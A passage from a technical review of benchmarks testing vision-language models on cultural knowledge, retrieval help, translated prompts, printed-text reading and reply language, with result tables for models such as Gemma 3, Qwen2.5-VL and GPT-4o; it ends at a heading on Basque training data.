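### Descriptions that made answers worse

Nikandrou and colleagues then gave the models information about the object named in the question: the summary from its Wikipedia article, a captioned example picture, or both. They tested Llama 3.2 only with the added text because they gave extra pictures only to models that accept several images.

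| Model | Nothing added | Description | Example picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGen-MM | 69.2 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 74.1 | 64.7 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer 2.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
| VILA 8B | 74.9 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Idefics2 8B | 70.6 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 79.1 | 53.2 | | |

All 17 open models in this experiment scored lower and answered "yes" more often when given the description. Three of the eight models that accept several images improved when given both the description and the picture.

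A description of injera mentions a spongy, pancake-like bread, and the photograph of ugali also shows a pale, starchy food. A model that checks only for a rough match will answer "yes". An easier version of the test supports this explanation. When the wrong object came from a completely different category, such as an animal instead of a drink, the description helped most models or did little harm. But the scores of Llama 3.2, Molmo and PaliGemma fell about as much on the easy version as on the hard one, so the longer prompt itself may have caused the drop.

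The descriptions did contain useful information. The researchers gave 100 of the questions, half of them with the answer "yes", to people who mostly didn't know the objects. People scored 73 with the description, 75 with the picture and 81 with both. With only the description, they also leaned towards "yes", choosing it 63% of the time. The experiment had no group without added information, so it can't show how much the descriptions helped. But it does show that people unfamiliar with the objects can use both sources together, which most of the models could not.

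### Models that can describe a thing but not recognise it

A model may also know about a concept but fail to connect that knowledge to a picture of it. Four of CROPE's five authors tested this with newer models using CulturalBind, a benchmark of 3,216 photographs of 1,090 concepts. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026), they asked each model to describe a concept from its name alone and to name the concept in a photograph.

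They also asked factual questions in two versions. The first has no picture and uses the object's name, as in "In which region is the nadaswaram commonly played at weddings?" In the second, the model sees a photograph of a nadaswaram, and the question calls it "this wind instrument." All the questions are in English. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Model | Describes the concept from its name | Recognises it in a photograph | Factual question with the name | Same question with a photograph |
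|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.9 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 20.1 |

Gemma 3 27B scores 18 points lower when it gets a photograph of a concept instead of its name, so part of its trouble with cultural questions comes from recognition rather than missing facts. This comparison, shown in the last two columns, changes only how the concept is identified. The gap between the 83% of concepts Gemma can describe and its recognition score of 43 exaggerates the problem, because a short description is easier to get right than an exact name.

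Larger models are much better at describing concepts but only slightly better at recognising them. From the 4B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, the description score rises by 21 points and the recognition score by less than 2. The two abilities are only weakly related across concepts. A model that can describe a concept is more likely to recognise it, but usually still fails to do so.

Two benchmarks from October 2025 also pair questions with and without pictures. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) covers everyday knowledge in 16 regions, using computer-generated pictures. Pictures often help the models, but the models frequently answer the two versions of a question differently, especially for lower-resource regions. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) gives each question as text, as speech and with an image, in both English and a local language, so researchers can vary the language and the format separately.

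Developers can also supply knowledge by changing a model's weights. In CulturalBind, a small update almost always taught a model to name what a photograph showed. After one type of update, Gemma 3 12B named 100% of the photographs it had trained on correctly, and 62% of other photographs of the same concepts. But it correctly answered only 17% of the factual questions about the trained photographs, and its answers to most of these questions were the same as before the update. The model could learn to call an instrument a nadaswaram without gaining access to what it already knew about nadaswarams. When many concepts were added one after another, scores also fell sharply by the 50th.

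### CVQA: the same question in English and a local language

CROPE and CulturalBind do not examine language. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) does, using 10,374 multiple-choice questions that local people wrote in 31 languages, covering 30 countries, with an English version of each. The questions have four options and cover topics such as food, landmarks, sports and pop culture. The question writers used their own photographs where they could, to avoid pictures that were in models' training data.

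One photograph from the Philippines shows a purple rice cake. The first question is what it's called (*Anong tawag sa kakanin na ito?*), and the options are *puto bumbong*, *suman*, *kutsinta* and *sapin-sapin*. The second is when people usually sell it, and the answer is the Christmas season. A model trained on text about puto bumbong but unable to recognise it in a photograph would fail the first question and probably have to guess on the second.

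| Model | English | Local language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.6% | 35.5% | 14.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% | 17.1 |
| CLIP | 42.7% | 30.6% | 12.1 |
| M-CLIP | 38.0% | 33.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (closed) | 66.9% | 68.5% | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 75.4% | 74.3% | 1.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 missed half the questions in English, so poor command of Tagalog or Mongolian can't be the main reason for those errors. Its score fell another 14 points when the questions were in the local language, to only 10 points above guessing. In 2024, then, it had trouble with both the content of the questions and the local languages. The two closed models had almost no language gap on average, but GPT-4o still missed a quarter of the questions in English.

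Telling the open models which country a photograph came from changed their scores by less than 3 points in either direction. That is not surprising for questions like the one about the rice cake, where all four options are Filipino and knowing the country doesn't eliminate any of them.

Showing the model the answer options matters far more. Romero and colleagues also ran LLaVA-1.5 without showing it the options, then chose whichever of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Its English score fell from 49.6% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its apparent knowledge came from comparing the options with the picture.

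As in other locally collected benchmarks, difficulty varies by country. Some teams mostly asked for the names of things, while others wrote questions that need deeper local knowledge.

### WorldCuisines: the same dish in thirty languages and dialects

*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses the same questions in every language. Its larger test set has 60,000 questions about food, consisting of about 2,000 different questions, each in 30 languages and dialects. The multiple-choice form has five options, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

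One question shows egg foo young, a Chinese omelette. In the text, the writer mentions having a nice lunch at a Japanese restaurant yesterday, then says they are about to eat this dish and asks what it's called. The Japanese restaurant is meant to mislead the model, and the options include *chawanmushi*, a Japanese egg custard. The right answer is *puyunghai* in the Indonesian version and *fu yung hai* in the French version. Other questions give a true hint, such as the country where people eat the dish, or no hint.

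The table shows percentage accuracy in naming the dish. In the free-answer form, the model has to produce the name itself, and a correct name in any language counts.

| Model | No hint | True hint | Misleading hint | Free answer, no hint | Free answer, true hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7 | 82.9 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 74.2 | 80.8 | 62.4 | 12.7 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 88.5 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 21.9 | 37.5 |

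A true hint helps here, unlike in CVQA, probably because the wrong options often come from other countries. A misleading hint lowers scores more than a true one raises them. Llama scores 14 points lower with the misleading hint than with none, although the photographs are just as informative. Any system that adds text to the prompt could have the same problem, because models may follow the text over the picture.

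The free-answer scores are very low even for GPT-4o, though some correct descriptions are probably marked wrong because they don't match a listed name. Still, a model that picks the right name from five options 78% of the time, but produces it only 17% of the time without options, has limited knowledge of these dishes.

### Text that contains the answer, and text that only describes the dish

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) combined CVQA and WorldCuisines to test 11 open models with and without added text. Without it, Gemma 3 27B did best on both, with 74.34% on CVQA and 66.20% on WorldCuisines. The researchers then gave the models an ideal text for each question to see how much a perfect source could help. The table shows these scores as percentages, along with the scores when an automatic search chose the text.

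| Model | CVQA, no text | CVQA, ideal text | CVQA, search | WorldCuisines, no text | WorldCuisines, ideal text | WorldCuisines, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 95.0 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 57.2 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 98.1 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.3 | 98.6 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 78.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.3 | 94.0 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 57.3 | 51.1 |
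| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5 | 97.5 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.1 | 96.3 | 66.2 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 51.1 |
| Pangea 7B | 49.0 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 |

With the ideal text, Gemma 3 27B gains 24 points on CVQA and 12 on WorldCuisines. The gain is larger on CVQA because the ideal texts there are based on the correct answers, so the model being tested only has to find the option that matches. CVQA has no reference texts, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL 72B write one for each question after showing it the photograph, the question and the correct answer. For a photograph of a Romanian flag, for example, the question is which part reflects the historical period, and the ideal text says that the central emblem does.

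Four people checked 200 of these texts and, unsurprisingly, gave every one full marks for supporting the answer. The CVQA result therefore shows that even Pangea, which gets only 49% right on its own, can copy an answer from a text, but not that the models would have answered correctly if they had known one more fact about Romania.

The ideal texts for WorldCuisines are more informative. People wrote them from Wikipedia articles and left out the dish's name and origin. The text for *dorayaki* describes two small, pancake-like patties around a filling of sweet bean paste. It supplies details the model might have missed in the photograph, including the filling, which may not be visible. To name the dish, the model must still have learned that dorayaki fits this description.

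Gemma 3 27B gained 12 points on these questions, which suggests that it had learned about some of the dishes but couldn't identify them from the photograph. It still got 22% wrong, perhaps because it hadn't learned about the dish or because the description fitted more than one option.

### Searching for the missing facts

In practice nobody can write an ideal text for each question, so the information has to come from a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In M4-RAG it works like this:

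1. The researchers build a library of Wikipedia articles in English and other languages, with about 307,000 articles for CVQA and 223,000 for WorldCuisines, and split them into sections.
2. For each question, a search model turns the photograph and question into a vector and finds the five passages with the most similar vectors.
3. The VLM receives these passages with the photograph, the question and the answer options.

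In one example, the photograph shows *Chitranna*, a South Indian dish of rice with lemon. Without a search, or with a search that uses only text, the models give wrong answers such as "Yellow Rice" and "Biryani". A search that uses the photograph finds a passage about lemon rice, eaten in India for breakfast, and the model answers "Chitranna".

The text-only search starts from a caption that Qwen2.5-VL 72B writes for the photograph. If the caption describes Chitranna only as yellow rice, the search may well return passages about the wrong dish. Text-only search lowered every model's score on both benchmarks. Gemma 3 27B's score fell to 66.0% on CVQA and 55.6% on WorldCuisines.

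Searching with the photograph worked better. With mmE5, the better of two search models, nine of the 11 VLMs improved on CVQA and six improved on WorldCuisines. The weakest models gained the most on CVQA, with 13 points for Pangea and 7 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B lost between 1 and 2 points on CVQA and slightly more on at least one of the food comparisons. Size doesn't fully explain the losses, because the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL also lost points on food.

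Even these modest gains may be smaller in practice. The researchers built the library by searching Wikipedia with several queries for each question, including the correct answer, so it is smaller than Wikipedia and has a higher proportion of relevant articles. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, because a model can pick the only option that a passage mentions.

### Why retrieval helps small models more than large ones

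Anugraha and colleagues measured how often a model kept a right answer after receiving the passages (retention) and how often it changed a wrong answer to a right one (correction). If a is the model's accuracy without a search, r its retention rate and c its correction rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × (1 − r)

The first term is the gain from correcting wrong answers, and the second is the loss from spoiling right ones. A model with a higher score has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. Suppose the passages correct 25% of each model's wrong answers and spoil 10% of its right ones. Gemma 3 4B, which starts at 59%, would gain about 4 points, and Gemma 3 27B, which starts at 74%, would lose about 1. In the actual results, the 4B model gained 5.7 points and the 27B model lost 1.8. So most of the difference between the two changes could arise even if both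 models used the passages equally well.

The real rates depend on the quality of the passages. Another model rated each set of passages for relevance from 1 to 5. When the rating was below 2, the VLMs kept only 40 to 60% of their right answers. With the most relevant passages, they kept 95 to 100% and corrected 80 to 90% of their wrong answers.

Larger models kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on what they learned in training and are less likely to change their answers, even when given good evidence. Another possibility is that the questions large models get wrong are harder than those small models get wrong, so a passage about the right subject is less likely to be enough to answer them.

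The ideal food descriptions also show that large models change their answers when the text is good. The descriptions removed 17% of Gemma 3 4B's errors and 36% of Gemma 3 27B's. For Qwen2.5-VL, they removed 21% of the 3B model's errors and 42% of the 72B model's. The large models' problem with retrieval therefore seems to be mostly that the search finds text worse than their own knowledge, rather than that they keep their answers whatever the text says.

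In a further experiment, the researchers searched with the ideal text instead of the photograph. Gemma 3 27B then scored 86.9% on CVQA, 13 points more than without a search. No real user could write that query, because it usually contains the answer, but the gain shows that the library held useful passages that the ordinary search missed. On WorldCuisines, where the ideal text doesn't name the dish, the same method lowered Gemma's score to 62.7%.

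### The same facts in other languages

In the experiments so far, the questions were in many languages, but the instructions and ideal texts were in English. Anugraha and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate first the instructions, and later the ideal texts as well, into the language of each question. Annotators checked the translations. Because the translations contain the same facts as the English, a lower score with translated text points to a problem with language rather than missing knowledge.

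The table shows the change in accuracy from the English version, in percentage points. The instruction columns are for prompts without added text.

| Model | CVQA, instructions translated | CVQA, ideal text translated | WorldCuisines, instructions translated | WorldCuisines, ideal text translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.5 | −6.5 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
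| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.8 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | −3.4 | −5.0 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | −2.3 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −3.3 |
| Pangea 7B | −3.5 | −6.4 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

Most models score only slightly lower when the instructions are translated. The drop is mostly 1 or 2 points in high-resource languages such as French and Spanish, but it is larger in low-resource languages and often exceeds 5 points in Amharic, Telugu and Oromo.

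Translating the supplied facts lowers scores more, and again the losses are largest in low-resource languages. Anugraha and colleagues report losses in these languages of up to 32.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL 32B and 28.8 for Pangea on CVQA. These are probably the losses in each model's worst language. About 15 of CVQA's 39 combinations of country and language are low-resource by the researchers' definition. If Qwen lost 32 points in all of them, its average loss across all 39 would be at least 12 points, but it is only 5. An average loss of about 13 points in the low-resource languages would be enough to produce that overall figure.

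Translation generally lowers Gemma's scores less than Qwen2.5-VL's, though Gemma 3 27B is an exception on CVQA, where it loses 6.5 points. The researchers suggest that small models lose less because they tend to switch to English, while large ones try to work in the local language and fail. The averages only partly support this. Gemma 3 27B loses more than the 4B model on CVQA but less on WorldCuisines, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B loses less than the 32B model on both.

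Pangea loses the most on food, even though its developers trained it for 39 languages, with material from many cultures. Most of its 14.5-point loss may come from the instructions, since translating those alone lowers its score by 10.5 points. Pangea is also unusually sensitive to wording. When Winata and colleagues replaced their English instruction with one that Pangea's developers recommended, its average multiple-choice score on WorldCuisines rose from 39.6% to 53.3%. Translating the instruction could therefore lower Pangea's score because the wording changes, rather than because the model knows the language poorly.

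The wording of the translations could also cause some of the loss from translated facts. A translated text may use a different word for a dish or custom than the answer option does, which would make the match harder to find.

When given facts in English, the models did very well on CVQA, even though the questions were in local languages. They may have understood the questions, or only looked for the option that matched the text. Either way, a retrieval system for a low-resource language would probably benefit from adding English passages when good ones exist. Strong models often did worse when researchers translated Polish questions into English, but adding an English passage leaves the question's original wording unchanged. Neither CVQA nor WorldCuisines includes Latvian, and there may be no good English passages about many Latvian dishes and customs.

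## Exams and free answers: reading the question and producing a usable answer

A model can recognise everything in a picture and still lose points because it misreads the question, especially if it is printed inside the image, or gives the right answer in the wrong language or format. Three benchmarks from 2025 help to separate these failures from misunderstanding the picture.

### Exam questions in eighteen languages

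*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025) contains 20,911 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 18 languages. The questions cover 14 subjects, from sociology to driving licences, and remain in their original languages. About 55% come with an image, and all have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

Lithuanian is included, with 680 questions, half of them with images, but Latvian is not. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the questions with images. Unscorable answers count as wrong.

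| Model | English | Portuguese | Lithuanian | Hungarian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 36.9 | 83.8 | 81.2 | 38.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 62.7 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 39.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 42.6 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8 | 73.3 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.4 | 59.2 | 50.3 | 28.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 35.0 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
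| Aya Vision 32B | 32.9 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 26.1 | 34.8 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 28.9 | 47.6 | 34.4 | 27.1 | 11.1 |
| Pangea 7B | 24.7 | 48.8 | 32.6 | 23.9 | 18.6 |

Every model here scores higher in Lithuanian than in English, but the exams differ, so this doesn't mean the models read Lithuanian better. The Lithuanian questions come from graduation exams, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, where models do well. On questions with images, Claude gets 93% of its scorable answers right in sociology and 44% in mathematics. Hungarian has more training data than Lithuanian, but no model in the table reaches 40% on the Hungarian questions, which all come from one subject.

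On the same two sets of exams, Qwen2.5-VL scores lower in Lithuanian than in Portuguese, but the gap shrinks with model size, from 17 points at 3 billion parameters to 9 at 7 billion and 4 at 72 billion. Larger models also lost less on Latvian and Lithuanian text, so this could be the same effect of size. But the Lithuanian exams may contain more questions that are too hard for a small model, and with 340 questions the sampling error is about 5 points.

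The images make surprisingly little difference, at least for small models. When Salazar and colleagues removed them, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's average score fell only from 36.9% to 33.4%. Most of its advantage over guessing seems to come from the text of the questions and options, although the questions are meant to require the image.

### Answers that could not be scored

The low English scores of Claude and GPT-4o have another cause. A program reads off each model's chosen letter, and if it finds no valid choice, the answer counts as wrong. The two numbers combine as follows:

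accuracy on all questions = share of answers that can be scored × accuracy on those answers

The table separates them for some of the worst cases. All figures are percentages.

| Model and language | Correct, all questions | Unscorable | Correct, scorable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, English | 36.9 | 41.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o, English | 42.6 | 33.9 | 64.5 |
| Pangea 7B, English | 24.7 | 11.4 | 27.9 |
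| Pangea 7B, Telugu | 18.6 | 45.2 | 33.9 |
| Aya Vision 8B, Bengali | 18.2 | 29.5 | 25.9 |
| Aya Vision 8B, Telugu | 11.1 | 56.8 | 25.7 |

Pangea scores 6 points lower in Telugu than in English, but 6 points higher if unscorable answers are left out. Aya Vision's 11% in Telugu is far below chance, but its scorable answers are right about as often as guesses. It probably couldn't do much better than guessing, and its failure to produce a valid letter lowered its score further.

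Leaving out unscorable answers can still overstate a model's accuracy, because the questions it fails to answer may be mostly hard ones. Claude's English accuracy could have been anywhere from 37%, if all the missing answers had been wrong, to 79%, if they had all been right.

Salazar and colleagues suggest that the closed models declined to answer English medical questions for policy reasons. Their breakdown by subject doesn't support this for Claude, which gave no scorable answer to 22% of engineering questions but did so for only 1% of medical ones. For low-resource languages, they suspect the cause is tokenisation, scarce training data or poor matching of text and images.

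Most open models rarely fail to give a scorable answer. Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave one to almost every question in every language, and in Lithuanian only Pangea and GPT-4o failed on more than 1% of questions (2.4% and 4.4%). However, the open models had an easier task. They always got instructions in English and only had to give a letter in a fixed format, while the closed models got instructions in the language of the exam and had to reason before answering. In the tweet experiments, the small models often gave answers that were hard to score when the instructions were in Latvian.

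### The same question as text and inside the image

Signs, menus and screenshots add another difficulty because the model has to read the language from pixels. *PM4Bench* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the same content in ten languages. Its largest part has 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o translated them from English, two native speakers separately corrected each translation, and another model chose the best version.

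The model gets each question in two forms, once as text with separate pictures and once as a single screenshot of the question, options and pictures, laid out identically in every language. In a third test, the model only has to copy out the printed question and options, and one wrong character counts as failure. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL 72B in per cent.

| Language | Question as text | Question in the image | Change, in points | Copied perfectly |
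|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.6 | 39.4 | +0.8 | 79.5 |
| Chinese | 38.1 | 34.3 | −3.8 | 79.1 |
| Czech | 37.1 | 34.2 | −2.9 | 69.2 |
| Russian | 36.9 | 35.1 | −1.7 | 64.5 |
| Serbian | 35.8 | 33.0 | −2.8 | 42.2 |
| Hungarian | 35.3 | 30.1 | −5.3 | 61.5 |
| Korean | 34.8 | 28.6 | −6.3 | 66.8 |
| Vietnamese | 34.6 | 30.5 | −4.2 | 73.5 |
| Arabic | 34.3 | 18.6 | −15.7 | 32.0 |
| Thai | 33.7 | 20.8 | −13.0 | 15.2 |

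English scores 3 points above the average of the other nine languages when the question is given as text, and 10 points above when the question is in the image. The English score hardly changes, so the screenshot format itself isn't the problem. Arabic and Thai account for much of the increase, but without them the gap still grows from about 2.5 to 7 points.

The share of the gap that comes from reading print varies by model. The next table compares English with the average of the other nine languages. Scores are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

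| Model | English, text | Others, text | Gap, text | English, image | Others, image | Gap, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.2 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 38.6 | 35.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 | 29.5 | 10.0 |
| InternVL 2.5 78B | 42.4 | 40.2 | 2.2 | 36.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| QVQ 72B (reasoning) | 48.5 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 39.9 | 31.4 | 8.5 | 38.2 | 27.3 | 10.9 |

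Nearly all of InternVL's 16.5-point gap appears only when the question is printed, compared with about half of QVQ's gap and less than a quarter of GPT-4o's. Larger models don't necessarily have smaller gaps on printed questions. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL has a 7-point gap, less than half that of the 78-billion-parameter version, because the larger model improved much more in English than in the other languages.

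Gao and colleagues call reading ability a key factor because, for 10 of the 11 models they tested, the correlation across languages between copying and answering printed questions is stronger than 0.5. This is weak evidence, since with only ten languages a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison of the two question formats is better evidence because the content is the same. The copying test also requires more accuracy than answering does. Qwen copied only 42% of the Serbian questions perfectly but lost just 3 points on them, presumably because a question with one misread letter is usually still clear.

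The difficulty of the script doesn't fully explain the results either. Chinese has by far the most complex characters of the ten languages, but Qwen copies Chinese as accurately as English. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of Chinese training data.

*PM4Bench* includes no Baltic language. Qwen2.5-VL 72B loses between 3 and 5 points in Czech, Hungarian and Vietnamese, which use Latin letters with diacritics as Latvian does, when questions are printed in the image instead of given as text. The drop for Latvian might be about the same or larger, since the model was probably trained on less printed Latvian.

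To help models read the exam images, Salazar and colleagues added captions and machine-read text, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B's average score didn't change. It gained 3.5 points on images that consist mainly of text and lost 6 points on tables. Tesseract, the program that extracted the text, sometimes produced garbled output, so a better transcript might have helped more.

### Free answers in Swahili and Urdu

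Multiple-choice tests don't require a model to write in the language being tested. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of writing with about 1,000 images per language, taken from English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu web pages. Each image comes with the article it appeared in. The articles average 392 words in Swahili and 373 in Urdu.

Five of the eight tasks need only the image:

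- listing the objects
- describing the scene
- explaining how things in the picture relate to each other
- dividing the picture into labelled regions
- writing a caption

The other three also use the article. The model has to find the parts that match the picture, find the parts unrelated to it, and list the places that appear in either.

Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer from 1 to 100 after receiving the image, the article and the scoring criteria. Two native speakers of each language also rated answers. The paper calls the ratings "accuracy", but they are not percentages of correct answers. The table shows ratings for listing objects when the article was in English and the answer had to be in the language shown. The models had no worked examples.

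| Model | English | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 89.8 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 80.0 | 78.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (closed) | 83.7 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral 7B | 38.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PALO 7B | 39.5 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| PALO 13B | 41.1 | 0.0 | 57.2 |
| MAYA 8B | 40.8 | 0.0 | 49.8 |

The best open model is about 30 points behind GPT-4o in English, and none of the open models has a usable score in Swahili. The zeros in the Swahili results can't be ordinary ratings, because the scale starts at 1. Atuhurra and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL gave unintelligible answers when given Swahili or Urdu text, and they describe Swahili results as missing for several models. The zeros seem to mean that there was nothing to rate. Averaging them with real ratings would make the models appear to know less about the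 pictures than they may.

All of the open models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the comparison is also partly one of size.

The researchers also asked the models for a rationale explaining how they had reached the answer. They conclude that rationales improve performance on every task, language and model, but several of GPT-4o's scores fell when it was asked for a rationale without a worked example. Its average over the eight tasks rose by only 0.2 points in Swahili and 0.9 in Urdu. With one worked example, the gains were 1.4 and 1.9 points. The human raters found that rationales gave them more evidence to go on, so a rationale could raise a rating by making the same answer more convincing to the judge.

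Other results also give reason to be careful with these ratings. PALO and MAYA score 9 to 16 points higher when they answer in Urdu than in English, although the article is in English both times. Their Urdu is unlikely to be that much better than their English, and a judge with weaker Urdu might miss mistakes that it would catch in English. On the question about places, people scored 81.9 and GPT-4o up to 90.8. Atuhurra and colleagues attribute the gap to human fatigue or carelessness.

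The scores are also strangely regular. Across the eight tasks and four languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite almost always scores exactly 3.7 points above GPT-4o-mini when neither gives a rationale. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-VL's rating by exactly 8.8 points on all eight tasks in both English and Japanese. Separate measurements would normally vary more. Unless there is a good explanation, the scores aren't a reliable way to compare tasks or languages, though small open models probably do fail to produce usable Swahili.

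### Why early LLaVA models replied in English

A model can also write a good answer in the wrong language. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* that early LLaVA models did this more often when the question came with an image. They asked 7,740 questions in 14 languages, each once with the image and once with a written description in its place. A program identified the language of each reply, and the researchers used 1,000 hand-labelled replies to correct for its errors.

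Adding the image lowered the share of replies in the right language by 6 to 14 percentage points for LLaVA 1.5 7B, 11 to 19 for the 13B version, and 43 to 53 for LLaVA-Gemma 2B, depending on the set of questions.

Any part of LLaVA could have caused this. Its backbone, Vicuna, learned mainly from English text, its image encoder learned from English captions, and over 99% of the examples that taught it to answer questions about images were in English. Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions to find out which part mattered. The table shows how much three changes raised or lowered the share of replies in the right language, in percentage points, for questions with images.

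| Change | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone trained on Chinese or German as well as English | +17 | +7 |
| Image encoder trained without any text (DINOv2) | −20 | −11 |
| Training examples machine-translated into Chinese or German | −16 | −37 |

Only changing the backbone helped. Replacing the English-trained image encoder made the results worse, so its training on English captions was probably not the cause of the problem. Translating the examples into German did not help either, which is surprising because one would expect a model trained on German answers to give more of them.

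The researchers also found that the image features reaching the backbone form a cluster separate from the text of any language. These features have much the same structure in a model trained in Chinese as in one trained in German, and they don't seem to be marked as English. Changing the backbone's internal states while it was running reduced the number of English replies, which also suggests that the backbone is the source of those replies.

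The comparison of designs has a weakness, though, because the statistical model allows each design change to affect only questions with images. A backbone that is better at replying in Chinese to all questions would therefore appear to reduce the effect of the image. The results show which models reply in the right language when given an image, but not whether the image itself has less influence on the language they use.

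Newer models, especially the large ones, seem to reply in the wrong language less often, judging by their answers to the open questions in PoVisLE. But those results don't show whether images still make wrong-language replies more likely, because that would require comparing replies with and without images. Reasoning models can also reason in English before answering in another language. In one example from Gao and colleagues, QVQ reasons in English about a Chinese question on three photographs of roads, then answers in Chinese. A scoring program has to ignore the reasoning and check only the final answer.

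### Strict formats and model judges

Strict scoring is easy to apply and repeat, but it combines knowledge with the ability to follow instructions and write correctly. PoVisLE's spelling rules are a mild example of this, and Aya Vision's missing Telugu letters are a severe one. Reporting unscorable answers separately, as Salazar and colleagues do, shows when this has happened. Whether those answers should count as errors depends on what is being measured. They should count in a measure of how well the model serves users, because a person who asks a question in Telugu needs a usable answer, but not in a measure of whether the model recognised the picture.

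A model judge can accept a correct answer in unexpected words, but it has to understand the language at least as well as the model it is judging. It may also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to the picture. In another part of *PM4Bench*, GPT-4o rates free answers for qualities including creativity and richness, and a version of GPT-4o is among the models it rates. If a judge scores Latvian answers too generously but English answers accurately, the measured language gap will be too small.

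Human checks on a random sample of answers can correct for this. Hinck and colleagues used a method of this kind, which in its simplest form is

corrected accuracy = judge's accuracy figure for all answers + (human figure − judge's figure) for the sample

Suppose a judge marks 60% of a model's Latvian answers as right. In a sample of 200 of those answers, the judge marks 62% as right, but Latvian speakers mark only 54% as right. The corrected accuracy is 60 + (54 − 62) = 52%.

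Correcting an automatic judge's scores with human labels introduces its own sampling error, which can be large. Hinck and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the accuracy of their models' answers and corrected the results with 1,000 human labels, but they couldn't tell whether any of the design changes had helped. They estimated that the German backbone gave a gain of 28 points, with uncertainty ranging from a loss of 35 to a gain of 91.

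Estimating a single accuracy figure takes fewer labels than comparing many designs. If the judge and the Latvian speakers disagree on one answer in five, the margin of error is about 6 points with 200 labels and about 3 with 1,000. Measuring a 5-point gap between languages with any confidence would therefore take at least 1,000 hand-checked answers in each language, more than there are tweets in the whole collection of Latvian tweets with pictures.

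## Basque: how much training data in the language closes the gap

If a shortage of training data causes the language gap, adding data in a language should narrow it. For dual encoders, retraining the first blocks of the text encoder on translated captions did narrow it. For generative VLMs, one of the clearest tests is in Basque, which has roughly a thousandth as much web text as English, a ratio close to Latvian's. Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues trained models with different backbones and different shares of Basque in their image training in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). About 20% Basque was enough for solid scores on translated benchmarks.

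### Making the Basque data by translation

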